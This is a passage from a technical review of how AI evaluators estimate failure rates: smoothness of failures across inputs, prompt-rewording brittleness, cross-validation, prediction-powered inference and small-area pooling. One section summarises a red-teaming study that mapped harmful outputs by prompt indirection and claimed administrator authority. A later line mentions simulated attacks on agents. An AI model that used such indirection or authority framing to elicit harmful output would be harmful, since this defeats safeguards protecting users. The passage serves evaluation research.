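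The searches also provide indirect evidence that failures vary smoothly. On a larger grid of 12,016 conditions, a search guided by a Gaussian process found an error above a high threshold in 40.6% of its 64-test attempts, compared with 10.9% for random search. A Gaussian process can have this advantage only if nearby conditions have related errors. But in some studies of Atari games, where the input included a short sequence of actions, random search did best.

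Shi and colleagues also found abrupt changes. In a navigation task called TwoRooms, they kept the target fixed and compared two starting positions they called "close in the input grid". The average error in the agent's predicted position was 13.2 pixels from one start and 89.0 from the other. From the worse start, the predicted position stopped changing after the first few steps, while the agent kept moving. The tool that converts the network's internal state into a position was off by less than 2 pixels in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. In another task, the agent had to pass through an opening in a wall. In 92 of 900 configurations, it went through but was predicted to stay on the original side.

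Shi and colleagues selected the TwoRooms case as an illustration and chose the 900 wall configurations deliberately, so neither result shows how common these failures are. Both results are compatible with the neighbourhood averages, because a wide region of high error can still have a sharp edge.

### Indirect requests and claimed authority

Researchers have to invent coordinates before they can map prompts. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used two: how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor, and how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator. A language model scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on both, and the researchers divided the resulting square into a 25 by 25 grid. Two other language models rated each response's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a failure.

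The three main systems produced very different maps. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, 370 of the 394 cells that contained any prompts exceeded the threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 did, with safe cells scattered among the harmful ones. None of GPT-5-Mini's 452 filled cells exceeded it.

Each cell keeps only the most harmful prompt found in it, so the maps show maxima, not failure rates. Maxima can look smooth even when failures are scattered. Munshi and colleagues tried about 15,000 prompts on Llama-3-8B, or 38 per filled cell if they were spread evenly. If 5% of the prompts in every cell produced harmful answers at random, about 86% of the filled cells would contain at least one failure, and the map would show an almost unbroken harmful region.

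The fragmented map is also hard to interpret because a cell with few prompts can look safe by chance. A different search method with the same budget filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B and found only 73 above the threshold, so the map depends on the search method as well as the model. In a smaller study of Llama 4 Maverick, three repeat searches found an average of 128 harmful cells, with a standard deviation of 84.

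GPT-5-Mini's map is flat partly because its scores never rose above 0.50. The harm score gives equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated confidence, so this ceiling may mean only that neither judge voted "unsafe". The model's average score was 0.47, so with a slightly lower threshold, much of the map would have counted as harmful instead of safe.

Munshi and colleagues present the maps as evidence that failures form continuous regions, but they assume that the space of behaviour is continuous. They also report abrupt changes at certain levels of claimed authority. They estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 for Llama-3-8B, so if the unit of distance is the side of the map, the harm score could rise from 0 to 1 across fewer than four cells. The study is good evidence that many prompts in different styles elicit harmful output from these models, but it can't establish how smoothly the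 failure rate varies with style.

### Small edits to a prompt

Other researchers make small changes to a prompt and measure the effect on accuracy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They grouped the edits into four types and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each type, averaged over six sets of questions:

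| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Typos and similar edits hurt all four models' performance more than paraphrases did, even though a typo changes one letter and a paraphrase can replace most of the words in a question. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of distance for predicting these failures. In an example from the documentation for *perturber* (2026), a tool that generates such edits, changing "of" to "off" switched a model's answer to a biology question from right to wrong. Romanou and colleagues caution that a language model wrote their paraphrases and may have made the questions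 easier by standardising the language.

Distance in meaning predicts changes in performance somewhat better but leaves a lot unexplained. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested two kinds of edit meant to preserve meaning. Replacing words with equivalents lowered Mistral Large's score on a general-knowledge test by 9.4 points, from 80.0, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 2.0. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) found that differences in meaning couldn't fully account for the drops in performance in systems that look up documents before answering.

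Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correct and incorrect answers into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of a model's total variation. At one half, the correlation between two versions of a question is about 0.5, the point above which copying a neighbour's result beats using the average. Each version ran only once, so some of the variation between versions may be random noise, and the correlation between the underlying failure rates is probably higher. On ordinary test questions, the result for one wording is therefore a reasonable guide to the result for another.

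Testing only the original wording of questions can miss most of the failures that rewording causes. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes 399 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly in their original form, so an evaluator who had tested only the originals would have predicted no failures. The model failed 93 of these questions under at least one rewrite, and for 92 of those 93 it answered another rewrite correctly.

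The same study found some regularity inside the model. The researchers paired failed and successful rewrites of the same question and compared how far each shifted the model's internal state. The failed rewrite caused the larger shift in 68% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. Combining this with a measure of how strongly the model amplified the shift raised the figure to 81%. As with other distances based on a model's own behaviour, an evaluator can calculate these measures only by running the model on the rewritten prompt.

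### When averages change gradually

Average accuracy over many questions can be steady while individual answers change. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added neutral context to school statistics questions and collected 30 answers to each version from 26 models. The change in the number of correct answers was centred near zero for every model. This supports interpolating the average across contexts of this kind, but gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others.

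Averages also tend to fall gradually as problems move further from familiar ones. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote school mathematics problems in several ways and tested 14 models at least five times on each problem. They measured average accuracy, not the worst result. For GPT-5 with medium reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.1 points when the problems were paraphrased, 1.3 when the names and numbers were changed, 2.6 when the story was changed but the numbers were kept, and 7.6 when the story, names and numbers were all changed.

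Distance alone doesn't explain this decline. Singh and colleagues discarded many of the versions on which three other models all agreed, so the remaining problems were probably harder. A separate set of edits, many of which change only a few words, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.8 points, far more than paraphrasing the whole problem did. Some of those edits alter the calculation, which can make a problem considerably harder even when it looks almost the same.

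Some average failure rates do jump. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measures how often language models flag harmless text or miss harmful text when they act as content moderators. On one test, Gemma-2-9B had a false-alarm rate of 26% and missed 6% of harmful items. When the researchers swapped the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag", false alarms fell to 4% and misses rose to 46%. Rewording the moderation policy left the rates almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, rewording the policy cut false alarms on another test from 97% to 49%.

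There is nothing to interpolate between the two possible orders of a pair of answer letters, but an evaluator can test both. There are far too many possible wordings to test them all. These moderators are small models, and early results on wording were often even worse. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 research that found gaps of up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats. The newer results in *Brittlebench* show smaller effects on average, although they come from different models and edits.

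### Four versions of an easy question

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) made the most recent measurement in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 136 families of four questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The four questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Each of 18 models, most of them released since the summer of 2026, answered every question six times.

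The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer each of the four versions correctly four times, 16 correct answers in all, and the same five models averaged 86%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time, so the failures are concentrated on particular questions.

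The 86% figure mixes randomness with sensitivity to wording. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and about half came from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. To isolate the effect of changing the version, one can compare the score for a single question with the score for a family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly four times. If the four versions in a family were unrelated, its chance of answering all of them correctly every time would be

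0.938⁴ = 77.4%.

If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 93.8%. The actual figure was 80.5%, which is about a fifth of the way up to 93.8% from the figure expected if their outcomes were unrelated.

Among the top 12 models, the correlation between versions of the same question was between 0.09 and 0.20. An evaluator who predicts the fourth version by averaging the results for the other three has a mean squared error of

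(4/3)(1 − ρ)τ².

For these questions, plain interpolation between near-identical versions would give an error 7% larger than ignoring the family and using the overall average if the correlation is 0.20, and 21% larger if it is 0.09. The best possible partial pooling of the three results would reduce the error by 9% and 2% respectively, compared with using the overall average.

Chance alone does not explain the isolated failures. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Together, the models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three versions. An evaluator who had tested only those three would have estimated a failure rate of about 3% for the fourth, when its true rate was closer to 72%.

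The selection of questions probably makes failure rates appear to vary less smoothly than they would in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong at least once. This excluded the many families that every model would pass, where the result for one version predicts the results for the others. The versions also differ in more than wording. More than half of the questions include an image, and misreading an image accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The higher correlation in *Brittlebench* is therefore a better guide to ordinary text questions, though it comes from older models.

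As models improve, their failure rates may change more abruptly from one question to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, was right at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions and right all four times on 97.5%, so its failure probability was close to 0 or 100% on almost every question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest, scored 83.6% and 52.6% on the same measures, so it had intermediate failure rates on many questions. A more consistent model fails less often, but evaluators are less likely to find a nearby question whose moderately raised failure rate would warn them of a failure.

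### Grouping by topic or by behaviour

Evaluators often report failures by topic, which helps only if failures cluster that way. But accuracy can vary widely even within a narrow task. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that language models' accuracy at counting depends on what kind of thing they count. For OpenAI's o3, the accuracy gap between the kinds it counted best and worst tended to widen when the model did more reasoning, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

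An alternative is to group questions by which models fail them. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) used 1,253 questions and programming tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. When a clustering program compared only the text, it left 45.2% of the tasks outside any group. When it relied mainly on which of 18 models failed each task, it left out 3.0%. Of the resulting groups, 86.7% mixed tasks from different benchmarks. For example, some science questions shared a group with arithmetic problems because the same models failed both.

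Some of these groups may not reflect real weaknesses. More than half of the pass-or-fail entries were missing, and Saban filled the gaps with averages. All four leading models also failed 453 of 500 basic programming tasks and 356 of 500 general-knowledge questions. Models of that generation usually do well on both, so scoring errors may have created some of the groups.

Saban's stronger evidence is a test on models left out of the grouping. The failures of the most similar other model predicted which groups a left-out model would do poorly on, scoring 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote of the other models scored 0.74. An evaluator could run several cheap models on an untried prompt and treat prompts with similar results as neighbours, but this would miss a weakness that only the system under test has.

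Conversation length also looks promising as a coordinate. Saban used a program to group 363 conversations by which of five models failed them, without giving it the conversations' lengths. All five models consistently failed the largest group, which had 162 conversations, mostly of the greatest length tested. Every model passed a group of 42, which contained only the shortest conversations. Saban had selected difficult tasks, so these groups don't give failure rates for ordinary conversations, but they suggest that the rate rises with length.

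In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing prompts alone groups failures by subject and mixes different kinds of error. They added a description of what went wrong to each failed prompt before grouping it, but in tests of five models, between 32% and 51% of the failures still didn't fit any group. A description of the error exists only after the model has failed, so it can help developers understand a weakness but can't help them assign an untried prompt to a group. Huang and colleagues also searched for failures, so a kind of failure that is common in their results may be rare in use.

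The rule for detecting a failure can also create false patterns. In one set of simulated attacks on AI agents, Saban found that a language-model judge scored 73% to 100% of runs as successful attacks, depending on the agent, although none of the agents had executed the harmful command. A failure map based on that judge would have shown a wide, consistent region of failures that didn't exist. Munshi and colleagues also used language-model judges to make their maps, and they say people should check the judges' scores.

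### Which surfaces look smooth

The best evidence that failures vary smoothly concerns physical positions and averages over many inputs. Prediction errors in PushT stayed high across large changes in position, and average accuracy on mathematics problems fell by a few points at a time as the problems became less familiar. An evaluator could reasonably estimate typical performance by interpolating across positions or levels of familiarity. These estimates may be unreliable near the edge of a high-error region, since error changed sharply in TwoRooms.

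Failures on individual prompts appear to vary much less smoothly, particularly in strong models that give the same answer every time. Rewordings of ordinary questions have enough in common for partial pooling to be useful, but on questions that current models tend to get wrong, the result on even a nearly identical version is a weak predictor. For language models, the number of changed words is a poor basis for interpolating between prompts. Which other models fail a prompt appears to be a better basis than the prompt's topic.

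None of these studies repeated trials at closely spaced points to measure how p(x) changes from one to the next, so they provide less evidence about smoothness than their maps and averages might suggest. Shi and colleagues measured large errors, Munshi and colleagues kept maxima, and the prompt studies compared a few separate versions of each question. Llama-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B also gave contrasting results on the same two coordinates, so a surface that looks smooth for one model may not look smooth for another.

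## Whether smoothness can be checked, and how random tests correct a smooth estimate

An evaluator who wants to interpolate therefore has to check whether the failure rate of the system under test varies smoothly. The existing grid results can't settle this, although they would be the easiest evidence to use.

### Two arms with identical grid results

Suppose one robot arm fails 5% of the time everywhere on the table, and a second arm has a failure rate of

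5% + 40% × sin²(10πx) sin²(10πy).

The added term is zero at all 121 test points of the 11 by 11 grid and rises to 40% at the centre of every grid square. It averages a quarter of that, or 10%, so the second arm fails 15% of the time overall, three times as often as the first. Neither surface has a jump or a corner, yet however many trials were run at the test points, the two arms' results would differ only by chance.

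Mathematicians call the added term a fooling function. *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) notes that they often use such functions to prove how large a method's error can be. Novak and Woźniakowski's proof for many dimensions relied on the same idea.

Cross-validation is the usual way to check a fitted surface. The evaluator hides some results, fits the surface to the rest, and compares its predictions with the hidden results. If the evaluator hides one grid point at a time and predicts its rate by averaging its four nearest neighbours, both arms pass equally well, because every hidden point has the same true rate as its neighbours. Because this check compares rates a whole grid spacing apart, it can reveal a gradual trend or a large failure region, but not a peak that rises and falls within one grid square. After the 605 successes around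 the disc of glare, it would find no error.

The same check can overstate the interpolation error on a smooth surface. On the bowl-shaped surface used earlier, bilinear interpolation is never off by more than 1 percentage point. The predictions for hidden interior points are off by 2 points, because hiding a point leaves a wider gap than any on the full grid.

### Hiding tests at random or in blocks

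Ecologists have argued for years about which samples to hold out when checking a map, because their samples are often bunched in a few well-studied places. Random cross-validation holds out samples scattered over the whole map, while block cross-validation holds out all the samples in one region at a time.

When samples are bunched, a randomly hidden test usually has close neighbours to predict it from, while much of the map is far from any test. Critics of random cross-validation therefore say it makes maps look too accurate. Wadoux and colleagues replied in 2021 that the block method makes maps look less accurate than they are, because removing a whole region forces the model to predict farther from its data than it normally would.

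In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated and extended Wadoux's simulation, which maps forest biomass in part of the Amazon. They knew the true biomass everywhere, so they could compare each method's estimate of the map's error with the actual error. The results partly supported both sides, because random cross-validation was too optimistic when the samples were clustered and block cross-validation was too pessimistic when they were spread evenly. Random and spatial methods can give very different estimates, as with a global map of soil worms they cite, which explained 46% of the variation according to random cross-validation and 19% according to a spatial method.

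Linnenbrink and colleagues prefer to hide tests so that their distances to the nearest remaining tests match the distances from the map's locations to their nearest tests. In their simulation, this method gave reliable accuracy estimates except when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where the estimates were still too optimistic. They say only a probability sample of the whole area gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy.

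They consider random cross-validation generally suitable for evenly spaced samples, which would include a grid. But cross-validation only reuses the grid results, so it adds no tests inside the grid squares. An adaptive search concentrates its tests around the predicted failure boundary, so hiding some of them mostly checks the surface near that boundary, where the error may be higher or lower than on the rest of the table.

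### Why estimates of the Lipschitz constant run low

An evaluator who wants to bound how high the failure rate could rise between tested points could instead estimate the Lipschitz constant L from the steepest slope between any two of those points. Even if the measured rates are exact, this slope is only a lower bound on L, and it is below L unless two tests happen to lie on the steepest stretch of the surface.

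Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that nobody can estimate an upper limit on L while some inputs remain untested, because L depends on the steepest slope anywhere. Keslin proves that a lower limit based on the test results approaches L as the number of randomly placed tests grows, but an evaluator with a few hundred tests can't tell how close it is. The estimates in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) have the same weakness, since they reach L only in the limit of infinitely many tests.

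Noise can instead make the estimate of L too high. With five trials per point, one failure at one point and none at its neighbor looks like a slope of 2 (20 percentage points over a distance of 0.1), even if the true rate is flat. So the evaluator can overestimate L where the rate is flat and still miss the steep part.

Underestimating how steeply a network's output can change can make a fragile network look safe. CLEVER, a score proposed in 2018, uses slopes measured at random inputs to estimate how much an attacker would have to change an input to fool a neural network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample in which the network first rounds its input to a staircase of fixed values, so its output changes only on the narrow ramps between steps. If the ramps take up one ten-thousandth of the input range, 1,000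 random slope measurements would all be zero about 90% of the time, and the network would seem almost impossible to fool. Goodfellow objected that CLEVER only estimates a bound on the change an attacker needs and does not prove one.

### Random tests in the area predicted to be safe

Tests at random positions between the grid points can check the map without assuming it is smooth. Suppose the map predicts the arm is safe over part of the table, and the evaluator runs 300 trials at positions drawn at random from that part. If none fails, the zero-failure bound puts the failure rate there below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. For an arm that always behaves the same way at the same position, this means at most about 1% of the supposedly safe area fails.

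The 1% is a share of the physical area if the positions were spread evenly, and a share of actual use if they followed the deployment distribution.

Random tests easily distinguish the two arms that had identical grid results. In 300 random trials, the first would fail about 15 times and the second about 45. The disc of glare is harder to find because it covers only 0.8% of the table, but 300 random trials have a 91% chance of landing in it at least once. In the other 9% of cases, the evaluator would report a failure rate below 1%, which would still be correct.

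The evaluator has to set the boundary of the safe area before drawing the tests. If one of the 300 trials fails and the evaluator redraws the boundary to exclude that position, the other 299 successes no longer support the same bound, and the new area needs a fresh sample.

### Correcting the map's average error

Random tests can also correct the map's estimate of the overall failure rate. Let p̂(x) be the failure rate the map predicts at input x. Then

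R = Σ w(x) p̂(x) + Σ w(x) (p(x) − p̂(x)).

The p̂ terms cancel, so this holds for any map, however bad. The first sum is the map's average prediction, which the evaluator can calculate without running the system if the deployment distribution w(x) is known. The second is the map's average error, which has to come from tests. If n random draws from the deployment distribution give outcomes yᵢ, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

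R̂ = Σ w(x) p̂(x) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − p̂(xᵢ)).

On average over random draws, yᵢ equals R and p̂(xᵢ) equals the map's average prediction. This average cancels out of the estimate's expected value, leaving R, so the estimate is unbiased even if the map is wrong everywhere.

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula for an average is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians described in the 1970s.

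For example, the arm that always fails to the right of the line x = 0.39 and never to the left has a true failure rate of 61%, but the interpolated map gave 65%. The map is exactly right except between x = 0.3 and x = 0.4, where it predicts failure rates that are 40 percentage points too high on average. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 random tests and ten land in that strip. If the map's predictions for those ten add up to 5 failures and only one occurs, the average error (actual minus predicted) over all 100 tests is −4/100, or −4 percentage points. Adding this to the map's 65% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

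The estimate would vary slightly from sample to sample, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The plain failure rate in the same 100 tests would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so an evaluator without the map would need more than 1,000 random tests to get an equally precise estimate.

This gain depends on the map predicting where failures happen, because the standard error reflects the spread of the errors yᵢ − p̂(xᵢ), not of the outcomes yᵢ. After the 605 successes, the map is zero everywhere, so each error equals yᵢ and the corrected estimate is the plain failure rate in the random sample. If a poor map's errors vary more than the outcomes do, using it makes the standard error larger.

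A tuned version guards against this:

R̂ = ȳ + λ (average prediction over all inputs − average prediction over the tests),

where ȳ is the failure rate in the random tests. Setting λ to 1 gives the previous formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the map. The best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for a similar case, where a language model grades answers and a smaller set of human grades is used to correct the model's grades. The model's grades are worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human grades, partly because the correction performs poorly with very few.

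The tests used to correct the map should be separate from those used to fit it. An interpolated map passes through the test results it was fitted to, so its errors at those points are zero and the correction would be zero too. The evaluator can keep a separate random sample for the correction, or split one sample in two, fit a map to each half, and correct each map with the other half.

### Why adaptive tests need reweighting

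Tests from an adaptive search aren't a random sample, so their average error can't go directly into the formula. Suppose the evaluator had placed all 100 tests in the strip between 0.3 and 0.4, where a search for the failure boundary would lead. The average error there is −40 points, and adding it to 65% would wrongly give an overall failure rate of 25%. Multiplying the error by the strip's share of the table, 10%, brings the correction back to −4 points and the estimate to 61%. But this works only because the map is right everywhere else, which tests inside the strip can't confirm.

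A better plan is to draw tests at random with unequal chances, keep every input's chance above zero, and weight each error by w(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling. If each test is equally likely to come from the strip or from the whole table, the weighted estimate is unbiased, and its standard error falls from 1.5 to about 0.5 percentage points. Weighting can't correct the estimate if the most uncertain input is always tested, because every other input then has no chance of selection.

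Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use this approach to estimate a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of N questions. They predict its answers from the records of earlier models and choose each question with a probability q that depends on the results so far. Every question asked contributes

average prediction + (y − p̂)/(Nq),

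where y is 1 for a correct answer and p̂ is the predicted chance of one. The average of these contributions is unbiased however poor the predictions are. On two collections of benchmarks, the method gave intervals as narrow as those from uniform random sampling with up to a fifth as many questions.

Savings like these aren't guaranteed. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no selection rule that was best on every dataset, and uniform random sampling was competitive with the alternatives. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), a standard reweighting method did worse than random sampling on two image collections, probably because its surrogate predicted poorly where the errors were. Adding a correction based on another model's predictions generally made the estimates more accurate than those from random sampling.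 Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also tried using a surrogate's predictions without any correction, which was sometimes the most accurate method when there were very few tests, but the surrogate's mistakes carried over directly into the estimate.

### Correcting each cell and then pooling

An accurate overall rate can hide errors in opposite directions. If the map is 4 points too high on the left half of the table and 4 points too low on the right, its average error is zero, so the correction changes nothing. Mozer describes a related problem in comparing two groups. If the predictions are off by different amounts in each group, a single shared correction leaves the estimated difference between them biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias. The evaluator can correct each cell separately, but each correction then depends on only a few tests.

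Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, deal with this by partially pooling the corrected estimates. For each cell i, they calculate a tuned corrected estimate zᵢ and its variance dᵢ. They then apply the Fay–Herriot model, which two statisticians published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places:

pooled estimate = γᵢ zᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) mᵢ, with γᵢ = σ²/(σ² + dᵢ).

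Here mᵢ is the rate that a regression predicts from the cell's known features, and σ² is the variance of the true rates around those predictions. If σ is 5 percentage points and a cell's corrected estimate has a standard error of 10, γᵢ is 0.2, so the regression gets most of the weight. With a standard error of 2.5, γᵢ is 0.8.

Beta-binomial pooling pulls cells together in much the same way, but it needs counts of failures and trials. The Fay–Herriot model works with any estimate that comes with a variance, so it can be applied to estimates already corrected with random tests. As tests accumulate in a cell, dᵢ shrinks and γᵢ approaches 1, so a bad regression affects the estimate less. Kawano and colleagues also tried a version in which related cells, such as task types from the same benchmark, share an additional effect.

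They tested these methods on two datasets in which they knew every outcome. One records how Microsoft's model phi-4 answered 9,324 questions of 34 types. They drew 10% of the questions at random, about 27 per type, estimated phi-4's accuracy on each type, and repeated this 100 times. As predictions, they used the answers of an earlier model specialised in mathematics, the answers of a small general-purpose model, or the share of earlier models that got each question right. The table shows the root-mean-square error across question types, in percentage points.

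| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the sample | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Plain average, then pooling | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Tuned correction, then pooling | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with related types sharing an effect | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

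With the two weaker predictors, the untuned correction was worse than ignoring the predictions. When Kawano and colleagues pooled without any predictions, by pulling the plain averages towards a common mean, the error fell only from 8.2 to 8.0 points. The lowest error, 5.9 points, was close to the 5.6 points for plain averages with twice as many questions.

The intervals improved as well. Every method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy between 93% and 95% of the time. On a score that penalises intervals for being wide or for missing the true accuracy, the best method reduced the penalty from 0.418 to 0.295.

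The other dataset, PRISM, contains 68,371 answers from language models, each rated from 1 to 100 by the person who received it. Kawano and colleagues divided the answers into 63 groups, by model and type of conversation, and again sampled 10%. A small language model predicted all the ratings for about six dollars. The plain averages had a typical error of 2.5 rating points. A correction based on the predicted ratings and a few facts about each answer reduced this to 2.1, and pooling then reduced it to 1.5. In the quarter of groups with the least precise averages, the 95% intervals shrank from 15 points wide to 7. Coverage stayed between 94% and 96%.

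One of those facts was whether the user had chosen the answer over its rivals. This was a strong predictor, since users gave an average rating of 81.7 to the answers they chose and 54.1 to the others. With only the language model's predicted ratings, the best method had an error of 1.9, which may be a better guide to the error to expect in systems that don't record users' choices.

### Choosing a pooling method from the sample

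The best form of pooling varied. On PRISM, letting related groups share an effect helped when the predicted ratings were the only information, but hurt when the facts about each answer were added. An evaluator who has only a sample therefore needs some way to choose which form of pooling to use.

Cross-validation is more useful here than on a grid, because the hidden results are a random sample of the answers in each group. Kawano and colleagues split the sampled ratings into five parts. They fitted each method to four parts and compared its estimates with the plain averages in the fifth. The trouble is that those plain averages are noisy too. The expected squared difference is

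the method's squared error + the variance of the held-out average − 2 × their covariance.

Each part contains only a fifth of the sample, so its average for a group is typically off by about 6 rating points, roughly four times the error of the best method. An evaluator who ignored this would mistake noise in these averages for error in the method being checked. Kawano and colleagues estimate the two extra terms and subtract them from the score.

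Over 100 samples, the methods chosen with and without this adjustment were about equally accurate, with errors of 1.54 and 1.53 points. But the unadjusted score put the chosen method's error at four times its true value, while the adjusted score was only 7% too high. Splitting the same number of ratings equally between fitting and checking led to a similar choice but overstated the error by a factor of 2.6. The accuracy of these error figures matters to an evaluator deciding whether to use the estimates or pay for more tests.

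### A slightly biased sample

All these corrections require a probability sample. Kawano and colleagues tested what happens without one by drawing a biased sample from PRISM and analysing it as if it were random. Answers that users had rejected were about twice as likely to be selected as the others. The correlation between an answer's rating and its selection was only about 0.03 in size, but the estimates stayed biased as the sample grew, and the coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%.

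More data makes the coverage worse because it narrows the intervals without removing the bias. If an estimate is 3 points too low on average and has a standard error of 3 points, its 95% interval contains the true value 83% of the time. If more data shrinks the standard error to 1 point, the interval contains the true value only 15% of the time.

The predictions didn't solve the problem, because the correction measured their average error on an unrepresentative mix of answers. The language model's predicted ratings also barely reflected what had biased the sample. They differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected answers, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28. Many companies review conversations because a user complained or a filter flagged them, so their samples may well be biased in a similar way. Kawano and colleagues note that the labelled data alone can't show whether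 a model of the selection process is right.

### Failures the correction doesn't reach

Even a true random sample corrects only averages. For the arm that fails to the right of x = 0.39, the correction lowers the estimated overall rate from 65% to 61% but leaves the map just as wrong near that line. If the map wrongly shows a small region as safe, the correction might change the overall rate by less than a percentage point while the worst-case failure probability remains 100%.

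Very rare failures usually don't appear in the sample. When the map predicts no failures and 300 random tests show none, every error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero. The evaluator should report the zero-failure bound of 1% instead.

The study of phi-4 avoided the same difficulty by excluding some question types. When the sampled answers of one type were all right or all wrong, the estimated variance of the plain average was zero, so Kawano and colleagues left that type out of the comparison for that sample. They left out an average of 0.6 types per sample. They had also excluded one type from the start because phi-4 answered every question correctly. The reported gains therefore come from question types with both successes and failures in the sample, and they don't show how well the method would work for a system that almost never fails.
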